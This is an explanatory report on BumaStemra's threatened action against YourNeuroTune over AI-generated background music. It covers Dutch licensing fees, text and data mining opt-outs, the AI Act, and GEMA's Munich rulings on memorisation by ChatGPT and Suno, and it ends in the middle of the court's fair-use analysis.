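# BumaStemra against YourNeuroTune: the Dutch dispute over AI-generated background music

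## How Dutch shops, cafés and gyms pay for music

In November 2026 BumaStemra, the Dutch society that licenses music for composers, lyricists and music publishers, threatened to take the start-up YourNeuroTune to court over AI-generated background music. The company sells subscribers "rights-free music" for shops, restaurants and sports clubs, and BumaStemra told it to stop by noon on 25 November (Darroch, 2026, *AI music platform facing legal action from recording artists*). As of 26 November, BumaStemra had not filed a lawsuit (Boles, 2026, *BumaStemra threatens YourNeuroTune over Suno-made AI background music*).

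BumaStemra is a collecting society, an organisation that licenses music for many rights holders and passes the fees on to them. Most Dutch businesses that play music to customers or staff pay it every year. In 2025 it licensed 145,600 shops, hospitality venues and workplaces, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag Buma 2025* (2026). Most of these businesses also pay a second organisation, Sena, because a recorded song is covered by two separate sets of rights.

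### The composition and the recording

A song's composition is its melody, harmony and lyrics, while a recording is one fixed performance of it. If a gym plays a cover of a hit, the songwriter and publisher have rights in the composition, and the cover singer and record company have rights in the recording. BumaStemra collects fees for the songwriter and publisher, and Sena collects them for the singer and record company. BumaStemra's *FAQ music users* explains to businesses that suspect they are paying twice that neither fee replaces the other.

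Strictly, a venue needs permission only for the composition, though people often say it needs permission for the recording too. Rechtbank Den Haag's *Vonnis van 9 oktober 2013* (2013), a judgment of the district court in The Hague in a case against a restaurant, sets out the position on recordings. Under article 7 of the Dutch Neighbouring Rights Act, anyone may play a commercially released recording in public without asking the performer or producer, provided they pay "equitable remuneration". A singer therefore cannot stop a venue from playing a recording, although a songwriter can, at least in principle, by refusing permission for the composition. In practice the gym owner sees little of this difference, because a joint service centre puts both fees on one invoice.

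The price of a CD or a Spotify subscription covers only private listening. A business must pay separately to play a CD to customers, and Sena's conditions rule out consumer streaming services in a business altogether. A radio station pays for its own broadcast, but Sena treats playing that broadcast to customers as a new public use, for which the business owes a separate fee.

Suppliers of background music also have to account for the right to copy music, which concerns them more than venues. BumaStemra consists of Buma, which handles the playing of music in public, and Stemra, which handles copying. A company that loads songs onto a server or hard disk and delivers them to cafés makes copies, so it needs an agreement with Stemra before the cafés play the music. BumaStemra's *Stemra overeenkomst achtergrondmuziek Digitaal* (2023) is the standard contract for such suppliers. It applies to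 digital files that contain works from the Buma and Stemra repertoire, meaning all the works the two societies represent.

### Where the mandate comes from and where the money goes

Composers and lyricists who join Buma transfer their public performance rights to it by contract, and Buma then enforces those rights in its own name. They cannot transfer the same rights for the same territory to another society, according to BumaStemra's *FAQ Music creators*. Buma had 39,748 members at the end of 2025: 37,145 composers and lyricists, 1,567 publishers and 1,036 heirs.

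Cafés also play music by songwriters who are not BumaStemra members, so BumaStemra has reciprocal agreements with sister societies in almost every country. When a songwriter in Milan joins the Italian society, BumaStemra licenses the songwriter's work in Dutch cafés, and the Italian society does the same for Dutch members in Italy. These agreements give BumaStemra a nearly complete catalogue. The district court in Arnhem accepted as fact that Buma and Stemra represented nearly all the protected music in the world (Rechtbank Arnhem, *Vonnis in kort geding van 21 december 2007*, 2007).

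The justice minister appointed Sena under the Neighbouring Rights Act to collect and distribute the remuneration for commercially released recordings. This statutory role matters to anyone who wants to sell music free of fees. A composer can stay outside BumaStemra by not joining, but a performer who does not join Sena does not obviously remove a commercial release from article 7.

After a venue pays, BumaStemra deducts its costs and divides the rest among composers and publishers according to the type of use. For music on radio and television in 2025, the deduction is 21.34%, according to BumaStemra's *Adminfees distributiejaar 2026*. Money for foreign works goes to composers through the sister societies. A café pays a flat fee based on its floor area, so a quiet week or a playlist of obscure songs doesn't change its bill.

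### What a gym pays in 2026

A gym might have 400 square metres of sports space, made up of a 300-square-metre floor with machines and background music and a 100-square-metre studio for group classes. The two organisations measure this space differently.

BumaStemra's *Fitnesscentra*, the price sheet for gyms, separates background music from "foreground" music, which is the music that people exercise to in a class. It charges for the studio on its own. Sena starts with the whole sports area, studio included, and then adds a supplement for the part where classes take place, as laid down in Sena's *2026 Tarievenoverzicht*. Both give a discount of up to a third to businesses that register of their own accord and pay on time. With that discount the bill looks like this:

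| Yearly fee, 2026 | BumaStemra | Sena |
|---|---|---|
| Background music / standard gym fee | €379.41 | €369.30 |
| Music for classes in the studio | €408.55 | €81.87 |
| Total | €787.96 | €451.17 |

Together the fees come to €1,239.13, before VAT on the BumaStemra part (Sena's fees are exempt). If an inspector finds a gym playing music without a licence, the gym loses the discount and pays €1,858.59 for the same rooms.

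Sena does not state in its price list whether the printed amounts include the 26.6% surcharge it has applied since 2022. If they do not, this gym pays about €120 more. A juice bar would also raise the total, because both organisations charge the hospitality rate for a separate room with food and drink. Sena's lowest hospitality band covers everything up to 100 square metres. A bar of 30 square metres adds €70.06 for BumaStemra and €674.32 for Sena, which is more than Sena charges for the entire gym.

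BumaStemra's *Hospitality* (2023), a price sheet since updated for 2026, puts background music in a café of 80 square metres at €448.02 a year after discount. Sena's fee of €674.32 brings the total to €1,122.34. Sena charges small shops less. In general retail it bases its fee on staff instead of floor space, and a shop where no more than five full-time employees can hear the music pays €95.53.

Brouwers (2026), in *'Functional, not for the charts'*, a profile of YourNeuroTune, wrote that these fees easily run into hundreds or thousands of euros per location. The published rates support this. A chain with twenty gyms like the one above would pay almost €25,000 a year, so a supplier that can lawfully eliminate the fees can use that saving to attract customers.

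### Rights-free music before AI

Businesses looked for ways to avoid the fees long before AI could generate a song from a prompt. But a business that receives no customers or guests and has fewer than three full-time employees owes nothing, whatever it plays.

For everyone else, the fees depend on the music. Copyright in a composition ends 70 years after the composer's death, so a restaurant can play Verdi without paying BumaStemra. If it plays a modern recording, however, it still owes Sena a fee for the performer and producer. To avoid both fees, a venue needs music whose composition and recording are both exempt.

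Sellers of rights-free music filled that gap. They use the term to promise that venues can play the music in public without paying a collecting society. It does not mean that nobody owns the music. A typical seller commissioned or bought tracks from composers who had not joined a society, acquired the rights in the compositions and the recordings, and licensed the music directly to venues.

This arrangement depends mainly on the composer not being a member. Buma acts on rights that members have transferred to it, so it has nothing to enforce for a composer who has transferred none. BumaStemra accepts this, telling businesses on its page *Do the creators of the music I use have to be a member* that it cannot act for non-members, pay them or license their music. *Horeca uitgebreide tarieftekst*, the full text of BumaStemra's hospitality tariff, likewise defines "music use" as playing music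 from the repertoire that Buma manages.

The exemption is easy to lose, however. Many songs have several writers, and if one of them belongs to a society, that writer's share is part of the society's repertoire. A composer who is not a member also keeps every right that a member would have transferred, and can bring a claim directly against the venue if the seller never obtained a proper licence.

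The recording is harder to exempt from licence fees. Music made available to the public online counts as commercially released under the Neighbouring Rights Act, so a track on a streaming service can fall under Sena's remit even if its composer never joined BumaStemra. A seller has a stronger case for exemption with recordings that it supplies only to its own customers.

Until 2021, a supplier could also owe Sena very little by filling its programme with American recordings. The Act then covered recordings only if the original owner came from a country that had signed the Rome Convention, a treaty on performers' and producers' rights, and the United States had not signed. A 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice forced the Netherlands to extend protection to American recordings, among others, from 1 January 2021. The surcharge on the gym's bill dates from that change.

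### Who has to prove what a venue plays

If a venue claims to play only fee-free music, a collecting society will eventually doubt it. This raises the question of who has to prove what the venue played.

In December 2001 the district court in The Hague put the burden on the society, Sena, which had sued NKP, an association of companies that ran cable television text channels showing advertisements with background music. Visser (2002), in *annotatie bij Rb. Den Haag 19 december 2001 (Sena/NKP)*, describes how the court applied that rule to set a price. The court assumed that half the music came from radio and CDs, and that 75 to 80% of this half belonged to Sena's repertoire. The other half came from Digi Music, a supplier of background music by satellite, and Sena's own research showed that only 20% of Digi Music's programme fell within the repertoire.

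The court considered 0.44% of the channels' net advertising income fair for a programme with 80% Sena repertoire, and a quarter of that rate, 0.11%, fair for a programme with 20%. The channels had to pay the average of the two, rounded up to 0.28%, for the period from July 1993 to the end of 2000. Sena got nothing for later years in this case because it could not yet show what the channels had played or would play.

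In a parallel judgment against Digi Music on the same day, the court saw nothing improper in a supplier trying to avoid Sena's repertoire. This helps anyone selling rights-free music in good faith. But the ruling should not be read too broadly, because both cases concerned companies whose output Sena could survey over time, and the fee was a share of income.

The societies had much less to prove against an ordinary restaurant. In the 2013 case, the owners of Borgo Antico, an Italian restaurant in Zevenhuizen, argued that they owed Buma nothing because they mostly played Italian folk music by composers who had been dead for more than 70 years. But inspectors who visited on 26 April 2012 had heard four songs by Eros Ramazzotti and one by Lucio Dalla.

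Rechtbank Den Haag rejected the defence, reasoning that "mostly" old music implied some newer music. It treated the inspectors' visit as a spot check and inferred that the restaurant had played such music on other occasions in 2010, 2011 and 2012. It awarded Buma €1,477.92 and Sena €754.79 for those three years, with no reduction for the folk songs. It also banned further unlicensed playing, with a penalty of €500 a day payable to each organisation. The restaurant had stopped appearing in the proceedings by then, so the inference went largely unchallenged. Even so, the case shows that a gym that subscribes to rights-free music but leaves the radio on in the changing room needs a licence for the changing room.

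A venue can also get into legal trouble because of its music supplier. In the 2007 Arnhem case, a café had a Buma licence, but its music came on a computer from a company that had no agreement with Stemra. New songs arrived every month on a CD-ROM. Buma and Stemra had fought the people behind the supplier in court for years without stopping them, and eventually took action against their customers.

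The café owner received warnings in June 2007 and asked to wait for the outcome of a Belgian lawsuit. Buma refused, cancelled the licence in July and sued. In summary proceedings, which are fast and lead to a provisional ruling, Rechtbank Arnhem held that the owner had acted unlawfully by continuing to use the system after the warnings. It ordered the owner to stop using the system and either surrender the computer or have the songs wiped, with a penalty of €5,000 for each day of delay, up to €100,000. The supplier's infringement was easy to establish because the songs on the computer were existing works from the repertoire.

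### How a model produces a track

Generative models let sellers of rights-free music fill a catalogue without hiring composers. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that software uses to turn a text description into sound. Designs differ, but the developer usually starts by collecting recordings, pairing them with descriptions of genre, mood or lyrics, and converting the sound into a compact numerical code. The next step is training. ICTRecht's *AI Music Generator Suno Infringes Copyright Through Memorization* (2026) treats this as a distinct phase of data analysis in its account of Suno, the American generator that BumaStemra says YourNeuroTune uses. The software hides or scrambles part of a recording's code, uses the weights to predict the missing part, compares the prediction with the original and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the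 weights capture regularities such as which chords tend to follow each other or how a bass line fits a drum pattern. A user can then type "upbeat electronic track for a spinning class, no vocals", and the model builds new code step by step, guided by the prompt, which a decoder turns into audio. The process includes some randomness, so the same prompt gives a different track the next time. The developer needs copies of the recordings during training but not to run the finished model.

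## 2024 to early 2026: BumaStemra's opt-out and its policy on AI music

Copyright includes the right to decide who may copy a work, even temporarily. A developer that copies songs in the EU to train a model therefore needs either permission or a legal exception. The main exception allows copying for automated analysis unless the rights holder objects. BumaStemra objected in 2024 with a statement on its website, but it is unclear whether such a statement is valid. The statement also has little direct force against training in the United States.

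### The text and data mining exception

The text and data mining exception is in Article 4 of Directive 2019/790, an EU copyright law, which the Netherlands adopted as Article 15o of the Dutch Copyright Act. The directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to find information such as patterns and correlations (quoted in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). Companies can use the exception for commercial purposes. Article 15n covers scientific research.

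According to Wolters Kluwer's *DPG Media et al vs. HowardsHome*, a commentary on a Dutch ruling, a developer who wants to train a model on a song needs lawful access to it, and the rights holder must not have expressly reserved "in a suitable manner" the right to mine it. If the rights holder has said nothing, the developer can copy the song without asking or paying. After a valid opt-out, the developer needs a licence. This copyright exception covers only copying, so it gives nobody the right to make the song available to the public.

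Some scholars argue that training a generative model isn't text and data mining, partly because the EU's legislators never considered it. Hugenholtz (2026) found in *De AI-Verordening, de Code of Practice en het auteursrecht* that German courts had not accepted this argument. Courts in Hamburg and Munich held that AI companies can rely on the text and data mining exception, although the Munich court did not extend it to memorisation, a model's retention of works in recognisable form.

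Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the EU's Court of Justice, took a similar view on 3 November 2026 in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. He advised that the exception generally permits training large language models, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). But he considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, and answered them only for completeness. The judges have yet to rule and are free to disagree.

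BumaStemra would be better off if the critics were right that training falls outside the exception, because developers would then need permission for every protected song and nobody would have to opt out.

### What BumaStemra reserved, and against whom

In its statement, BumaStemra invokes Article 15o and requires anyone who wants to mine its repertoire for AI development to get authorisation first, on terms that pay composers, lyricists and publishers fairly. It asks developers to send requests by e-mail.

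The opt-out covers only compositions, but anyone who copies a recording also copies the composition in it. A developer with a licence only from a record company would still lack permission for the composition.

BumaStemra's opt-out statement does not specify whether it covers the foreign songs that BumaStemra licenses through its sister societies. The French society Sacem has issued an opt-out for its own members, which a French songwriter can rely on with more certainty than BumaStemra's.

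An opt-out applies to whoever makes the training copies, so BumaStemra's reservation affects Suno more directly than a customer such as YourNeuroTune. The customer has a separate problem if an output reproduces an existing song.

On its page *My works appear in an AI training dataset*, BumaStemra says that any unlicensed use since the opt-out infringes copyright and gives rights holders a basis for claiming compensation. But it also tells members there that lawsuits by its German and Danish sister societies, GEMA and Koda, should clarify whether AI companies may train on protected works and under what conditions. If those questions are open, the infringement is less certain than BumaStemra suggests.

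### Can a machine read a statement on a website?

For material available online, Article 4 mentions machine-readable means as a suitable way to opt out. Developers collect such material with crawlers, programs that visit websites and copy what they find. Many sites have a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages crawlers should not visit, and a crawler can check it before copying anything. There is no obvious reason for a crawler copying a song from a video platform to visit BumaStemra's website as well.

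In *AI (Act) en auteursrecht*, Visser (2024) discussed opt-outs that Sacem and Pictoright, the Dutch society for visual artists, had posted online on behalf of all their members. Visser considered the legal force of such collective statements unclear and left open whether machine-readability was decisive. The same doubts apply to BumaStemra's statement, which takes the same form.

On 30 October 2024, the Amsterdam District Court became the first Dutch court to examine an opt-out closely. Newspaper publishers including DPG Media and Mediahuis had sued HowardsHome, a service that sent customers links to news items with short extracts. The publishers had reserved their rights against well-known AI crawlers such as ChatGPT-User and CCBot, but the court found that this reservation did not validly exclude HowardsHome.

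Commentators disagree about why. According to Wolters Kluwer's commentary, the ruling means that an opt-out must identify the parties it targets. The law firm CMS's *DPG Media B.V. Mediahuis Nederland B.V. Mediahuis NRC B.V. v Knowledge Exchange* gives a narrower explanation, that the publishers failed to back up their claim that the reservation was machine-readable, which HowardsHome disputed. BumaStemra expressly addresses every developer, so it arguably avoids the first problem, but it would still have to show that its opt-out is machine-readable.

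A Danish court was more lenient in October 2025, holding that a ban on scraping or data mining in a publicly accessible web policy could be an appropriate reservation, according to *LAION Round 2* (2025), an analysis by the digital policy organisation Open Future. Neither the Danish case nor the Amsterdam one was about AI training.

The most detailed ruling came from the higher regional court in Hamburg in December 2025. The photographer Kneschke had sued LAION, which compiles AI training datasets, for downloading photographs to check whether their captions matched the images. The website's terms reserved the rights in ordinary prose. In 2024 a lower court had suggested that such prose might be machine-readable, because language models can process it.

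The appeal court decided otherwise. It required a reservation that software can recognise and act on by skipping the work. It also judged the terms by the technology available when LAION copied the photographs, in the second half of 2021. Language models that can interpret legal prose were not yet widely available then. In its analysis, Open Future doubts that the court would decide the same way about copying done in 2025.

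Szpunar's opinion points in that direction too. Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that he accepts robots.txt and would accept a reservation in terms of use if current crawlers reliably understand it. Guidance from KVAN, the association of Dutch archivists, is more cautious. Its *Kennisdocument Tekst- en Datamining in de Auteurswet* (2026) recommends combining robots.txt with a protocol that attaches reservations to individual works and a passage in the website's general terms. It advises against relying on a sentence in a footer or disclaimer.

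BumaStemra's statement is better than the Hamburg terms in that it explicitly names text and data mining, while the Hamburg terms had to be interpreted to determine whether they covered it. Its weakness is that it sits on BumaStemra's own website, while the works it covers appear on many others. None of these rulings concerned such a statement, and even a crawler that can interpret legal prose has to find it first. A songwriter can add an opt-out signal to a personal website, but streaming services control their own robots.txt files.

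### Copying done earlier or outside the EU

An opt-out is most useful against future copying. Visser noted that most online material carried no opt-out when developers processed it, and that developers probably cannot remove it from their models. It was unclear whether they would have to destroy those models and start over.

The Hamburg court focused on the time of copying, so a developer that lawfully copied an unreserved song in 2022 could argue that BumaStemra's 2024 statement came too late. If the same developer copied the song again in 2025 to train a new model, the court's approach suggests that the statement would count, provided the statement was valid. A developer that took the song from a pirate site has a weaker defence in both years, because the exception requires lawful access.

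The location of training is a bigger obstacle to the opt-out. Hugenholtz explains that the law of the country where training happens governs the copying, and that companies trained the most popular models in the United States or elsewhere outside the EU. American copyright law has no special rule on mining and no opt-out. American judges decide whether copying is "fair use", a general exception whose application to AI training is disputed. If Suno made its training copies in the United States, BumaStemra's Dutch opt-out would not by itself make them unlawful.

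### Copyright duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act offers another way to reach foreign developers. Under Article 53, companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by identifying and respecting opt-outs. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the material used for training. The summary need not list every song, but rights holders can use it to look for signs that a developer ignored an opt-out.

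These duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. Companies whose models were already on the European market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed only the rules for high-risk systems, which the Act treats separately from general-purpose models (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). In an extreme case, a company that breaks the rules for general-purpose models can be fined 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

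These rules may not cover music generators. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of different tasks. A developer could argue that a model that only makes songs does neither.

Even for models that qualify, scholars disagree about whether the copyright duty covers training outside the EU. The Act's preamble applies the duty wherever companies train, but the binding article does not repeat this. According to Hugenholtz, some conclude that the duty applies only where EU copyright law already applies, while others, including a senior European Commission official, treat it as a condition for entering the European market. Hugenholtz suggests a compromise in which foreign developers would have to honour opt-outs wherever they collect data and train, but would not have to follow the rest of EU copyright law.

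BumaStemra would gain most from the second or third interpretation, but it might not be able to enforce the duty itself. A breach of Article 53 is a regulatory offence that the Commission can punish, not copyright infringement. German scholars are divided over whether rights holders can also sue over it.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 spells out the duty in more detail. Its signatories include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. They promise to obey robots.txt, keep their crawlers away from known pirate sites and take measures against outputs that infringe copyright. They also promise to recognise other machine-readable signals that are international standards or widely used by rights holders. A plain statement on a collecting society's website does not clearly qualify as such a signal.

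### Registering music made partly with AI

BumaStemra does not object to composers using AI. Since April 2025 its members have been able to register works that involve AI, according to its *Update TaskForce AI* (2025). The update also describes a trip to Brussels with the DJ Reinier Zonneveld, who uses AI in his music, to ask members of the European Parliament for stricter rules on AI training.

A member who writes lyrics and has a generator compose the music can register the song. BumaStemra's system cannot register a work without a composer, so the member enters "AI BumaStemra" as the composer of the generated part. BumaStemra collects no royalties for that part.

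Members decide for themselves whether they made enough creative choices to count as authors, and BumaStemra assumes they are right. It says it adopted this policy because it has a legal duty to represent all copyright holders and because many members already work with AI. The policy's weakness is that members have a financial reason to overstate their contribution, since only the human part earns royalties.

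The law doesn't give them a precise test either. Visser considered it evident that copyright requires human creativity, but found no European ruling on whether detailed prompts or a careful selection of outputs would be enough. The closest guidance was a 2011 judgment on portrait photographs, in which the Court of Justice recognised that a photographer can make creative choices before, during and after taking a picture.

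These rules partly support the idea of rights-free AI music. If a model generated a track without creative choices by any person, BumaStemra would collect nothing for it under its own policy. A café that played only such tracks would have a good argument that it owed BumaStemra no fee, as long as the tracks did not reproduce protected songs.

### The detection pilot

BumaStemra relies on its members' declarations, so it has an interest in checking them. It spent several months testing software that estimates whether a piece of music is fully AI-generated. It gave technology companies a large number of sound files, and their systems assigned each piece a confidence score. BumaStemra published its findings on 1 May 2025.

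The detection systems recognised music from some generators, including Suno, more precisely than music from lesser-known ones. But they also flagged works composed before AI music platforms became popular as probably AI-generated. BumaStemra (2025) concluded that the technology was not yet fully reliable, and its partners are using the errors to improve their systems.

Older works make a good test because a person almost certainly wrote them, so a high score is a clear mistake. With a new song, BumaStemra often cannot tell whether the software or the composer is wrong. Its announcement gives no error rates, but even software that wrongly flagged only 1% of 100,000 human-made works would put 1,000 of them under suspicion. A score can justify asking a composer for more information, but it is weak evidence for refusing payment.

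On 20 April 2026 BumaStemra extended the pilot to music publishers. The first phase had covered individual registrations by composers and lyricists, and the new one adds publishers' catalogues. BumaStemra (2026) wants to avoid paying for works without copyright, because that money would come out of human creators' income. It cited the streaming service Deezer, which had reported that AI-generated tracks made up more than a third of its daily uploads and that about 80% of their streams were fraudulent. Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that by October 2026 AI-generated tracks made up more than half of uploads on peak days.

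The software in the pilot estimates how a track was made. It cannot show whether the track copies a particular song, which similarity screening is meant to detect, or whether the generator's developer had permission to train on BumaStemra's repertoire.

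## November 2025 to July 2026: the Munich rulings against OpenAI and Suno

GEMA, BumaStemra's counterpart in Germany, has won two lawsuits against AI companies. In November 2025 it beat OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced, and on 31 July 2026 it beat Suno over six compositions. The 42nd civil chamber of Landgericht München I (LG München I), a regional court in Munich, decided both cases and held each time that a model can itself be an unlawful copy of a song.

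### Nine lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA sued OpenAI in November 2024 over nine German song lyrics. They include Kristina Bach's "Atemlos durch die Nacht", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and a birthday song by Rolf Zuckowski (Henneberg, 2026, *GEMA vs. the AI Titans (Suno.ai & OpenAI)*).

ChatGPT produced the complete lyrics in response to very simple prompts, according to *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025) by the Swiss collecting society SUISA. GEMA adds on its page about the lawsuits that ChatGPT did this without internet access, so the words must have come from the model and not from a web search.

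The court compared ChatGPT's answers with the original lyrics to decide whether the model had memorised them. The texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, according to *LG München*, PwC's summary of the ruling.

The judges then had to decide whether memorisation counts as copying. A language model has no file containing the words of "Männer", only weights that make some words more likely to follow others. The court ruled that this was still copying because, according to the headnotes to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the model holds the lyrics in a physical form and people can make them perceptible indirectly, in this case with a prompt. Henneberg reports that the court compared this to MP3 files, which are copies of songs even though compression discards part of the sound.

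The court found that the text and data mining exception did not cover the song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's model. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the court considered the preparation of training data, the training itself and the use of the finished model separately, so the exception could still cover copies made for analysis. But a memorised lyric stays in the model after the analysis, and the court saw no mining purpose in keeping it there.

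This may be compatible with the Hamburg ruling on LAION, which concerned compiling a dataset and not a trained model. But Henneberg points out that the Hamburg court read the exception more broadly, so the two courts may also disagree about training.

The court held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers because OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the model and trained it. It found that users do not take over that control by asking for a lyric. The court rejected only GEMA's claim that OpenAI had violated songwriters' personality rights because ChatGPT attributed garbled lyrics to them. OpenAI had to pay 80% of the costs and GEMA 20%.

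Förster (2026), a law professor, found only partial support among legal scholars for the ruling that a model can contain a copy. A week before the ruling, the High Court of England and Wales had found that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store copies of its training images, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026). Both findings can be right because they concern different models. Whether a model has memorised a work is a question of fact that a court has to answer for each work and each model.

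### Six compositions and 338 prompts

GEMA sent Suno a warning letter on 17 January 2025 and sued four days later. GEMA says in its release on the judgment, *Court rules in favour of music creators*, that Suno had not responded to repeated requests to license the songs. It presents its lawsuits as test cases and wants AI companies to pay for its repertoire rather than stop using it.

Reports differ on which songs were involved, partly because the list changed. When GEMA filed the suit, its *Fair remuneration demanded* (2025) listed songs by Alphaville, Kristina Bach, Lou Bega, Frank Farian and Modern Talking. Modern Talking's "Cheri Cheri Lady" is not in the judgment. LG München I (2026) ruled on six compositions, including only the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Lyrics and recordings were not at issue this time. GEMA noticed that the voices in Suno's outputs resembled those of the best-known performers,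 but it does not represent performers and made no claim about this.

To produce the outputs, GEMA's employees and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style into versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno. They gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. For each song they repeated the same prompt:

| Song | Style entered | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German popular song) | 176 |
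| "Big in Japan" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | Latino pop | 4 |

Suno makes two tracks for every prompt, so these 338 prompts should have produced 676 tracks. GEMA submitted one for each song, saying it showed the infringement most clearly, and maintained that the others infringed too. The prompt counts therefore don't show how often Suno reproduces a song. "Atemlos" may have taken 176 attempts, or GEMA may have kept prompting after it had a usable match.

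GEMA's tests also provide little evidence about prompts without lyrics. Suno explained in its written submissions that when a training set contains several versions of a song, the model learns strong links between the song's title or lyrics and its musical features, so a prompt with those words tends to produce similar music. A request for an instrumental track in a general style lacks these cues.

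Exact lyrics are not essential, however. The court cited *Bob's Confetti* (2025), in which Roh and colleagues entered nonsense texts that imitated the sound, rhyme and rhythm of real lyrics. Suno was particularly likely to respond with music very close to the original song.

### The hearing of March 2026

The court had planned to hear the case on 26 January 2026, but Suno tried to have the presiding judge, Elke Schwager, removed. She had also presided over the OpenAI case. The motion failed, but Suno still had time to appeal that decision, so the court moved the hearing to 9 March. At the hearing, the judges played all six originals and the six outputs.

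Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the six songs. Its dataset contained millions of complete recordings, and it had copied the six songs from YouTube by "stream-ripping", which turns a stream into a permanent file. Suno had circumvented YouTube's protection against this, a "rolling cipher" whose frequently changing algorithm generates the hidden address of each audio or video file.

Suno disputed nearly everything else, beginning with whether the songs were original enough for copyright. The judges examined the songs one by one and found, for example, that the verse of "Daddy Cool" works as a question that the chorus answers. Part of "Rasputin" clearly resembles a Turkish folk song, but its writers had combined that part with a new chorus. Suno's own expert conceded that parts of the songs were original. The judges refused to appoint another expert because they considered themselves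 familiar enough with music to decide.

Suno also questioned GEMA's right to sue. GEMA had prepared for this by signing additional agreements with songwriters, their heirs or other representatives, and publishers between September 2024 and October 2025. These agreements expressly gave it the exclusive right to license the songs for AI training and outputs. One of the three writers of the Alphaville songs "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" did not sign. The court held that the other two could seek an injunction without the third and could authorise GEMA to do so for them.

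The court had announced its judgment for 12 June but delivered it on 31 July.

### How the court found the songs in the model

As in the OpenAI case, the judges looked for memorisation by comparing the originals with the outputs. LG München I defined memorisation as the model retaining at least part of a work's content, not only patterns and correlations. The retained part need not be complete or exact. An audio model discards detail during training anyway, much of it hard for people to hear.

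The judges examined musical details to decide whether an output matched the original. According to PPC Land, the judgment discusses alternating bass figures and a melody in which a minor sixth had replaced a major sixth. The judges concluded that listeners would recognise the songs despite such differences.

Suno's main explanation was that GEMA had provoked the similarity. It argued that complete lyrics determine a melody's rhythm and contour, and that GEMA had spent months giving the model as much information about the songs as possible. The court disagreed, reasoning that lyrics affect which syllables a singer stresses, but that the same words can fit entirely different melodies, chords and tempos. It also found that repeating a prompt did not steer the model, because every attempt started from the same text and weights.

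The court's reasoning on this point is persuasive, because lyrics and a title identify the song a user has in mind but help reproduce the tune only if the model has retained something of it. The judges also noted that Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the matches and did not itself attribute them to chance.

Suno also argued that its model was too small to store even 1% of the training data. The court considered this irrelevant because GEMA claimed only that the model contained six particular songs. A model too small to store most of its training data can still memorise a few songs that appear many times in that data.

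Another objection was that nobody can play a song from a model's weights as they would from a file. The court answered that a copy may need a device or another intermediate step before people can perceive it, and that a prompt was enough. The court also considered it irrelevant that the song was scattered across many weights, since some image files also spread their information throughout the file.

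The randomness in Suno's outputs made no difference either. Given identical input, the system's core neural networks calculate identical probabilities, and chance enters only when the software then chooses among the possible next pieces of sound. The court could therefore accept that a model had memorised a song even if the same prompt didn't reproduce it every time.

This copying took place in Germany, because Suno keeps its models on servers there to respond quickly to German users. The judges could therefore apply German copyright law to the stored songs, regardless of where Suno had trained the models.

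### Why the mining exception failed again

The court gave two independent reasons why the text and data mining exception did not cover the songs in the model. First, it repeated its view from the OpenAI case that permanently memorising a work does not serve analysis. Second, Suno lacked the lawful access that the exception requires because it had circumvented the rolling cipher.

The first reason could affect many developers besides Suno. According to PPC Land, the judges held that if developers cannot yet prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works. But they acknowledged that "not all models memorize their training data". A developer whose model retains no recognisable works could cite that sentence in its defence.

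The court also found that YouTube had used its robots.txt file, its terms of use and the cipher itself to reserve the right to mine its content. Suno had argued that YouTube had no such reservations in place when Suno collected the songs in 2023 and early 2024, and that a robots.txt command cited by GEMA was missing until at least June 2025.

GEMA had its own reservation in the legal notice on its website, much like BumaStemra's. Suno objected that a crawler could not find it there and that it was not attached to any particular song. The three reservations on YouTube do not resolve that objection, so BumaStemra gains less from this part of the ruling than GEMA did.

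Complying with the EU's AI Act would not have protected Suno either. *GEMA v Suno* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Bristows, reports that the judges saw the Act's copyright and transparency duties as a way to help rights holders enforce their rights. Fulfilling those duties does not make an infringement lawful.

### Training in the United States

GEMA originally sued over what Suno did in Germany. In October 2025 it added a claim about the training, which had taken place in the United States. Suno replied that a German court had no authority to rule on the training.

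The court relied on a German rule that lets a collecting society sue over several infringements by the same person in any court that has jurisdiction over one of them. Lawmakers introduced the rule in the 1960s, and their example was a promoter who travelled from town to town staging unlicensed music. The judges saw nothing in the wording that required every infringement to take place in Germany. Suno's service infringed rights in Munich, so GEMA could also sue there over the American training. Other rights holders, such as record companies, can't use this rule, as Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) points out.

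After accepting the claim, the court had to apply American law to it. According to *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), an analysis by the law firm SKW Schwarz, the judges researched that law themselves, partly in the library of a Max Planck Institute in Munich, instead of asking an expert. They then worked through the four factors that decide whether copying is fair use.

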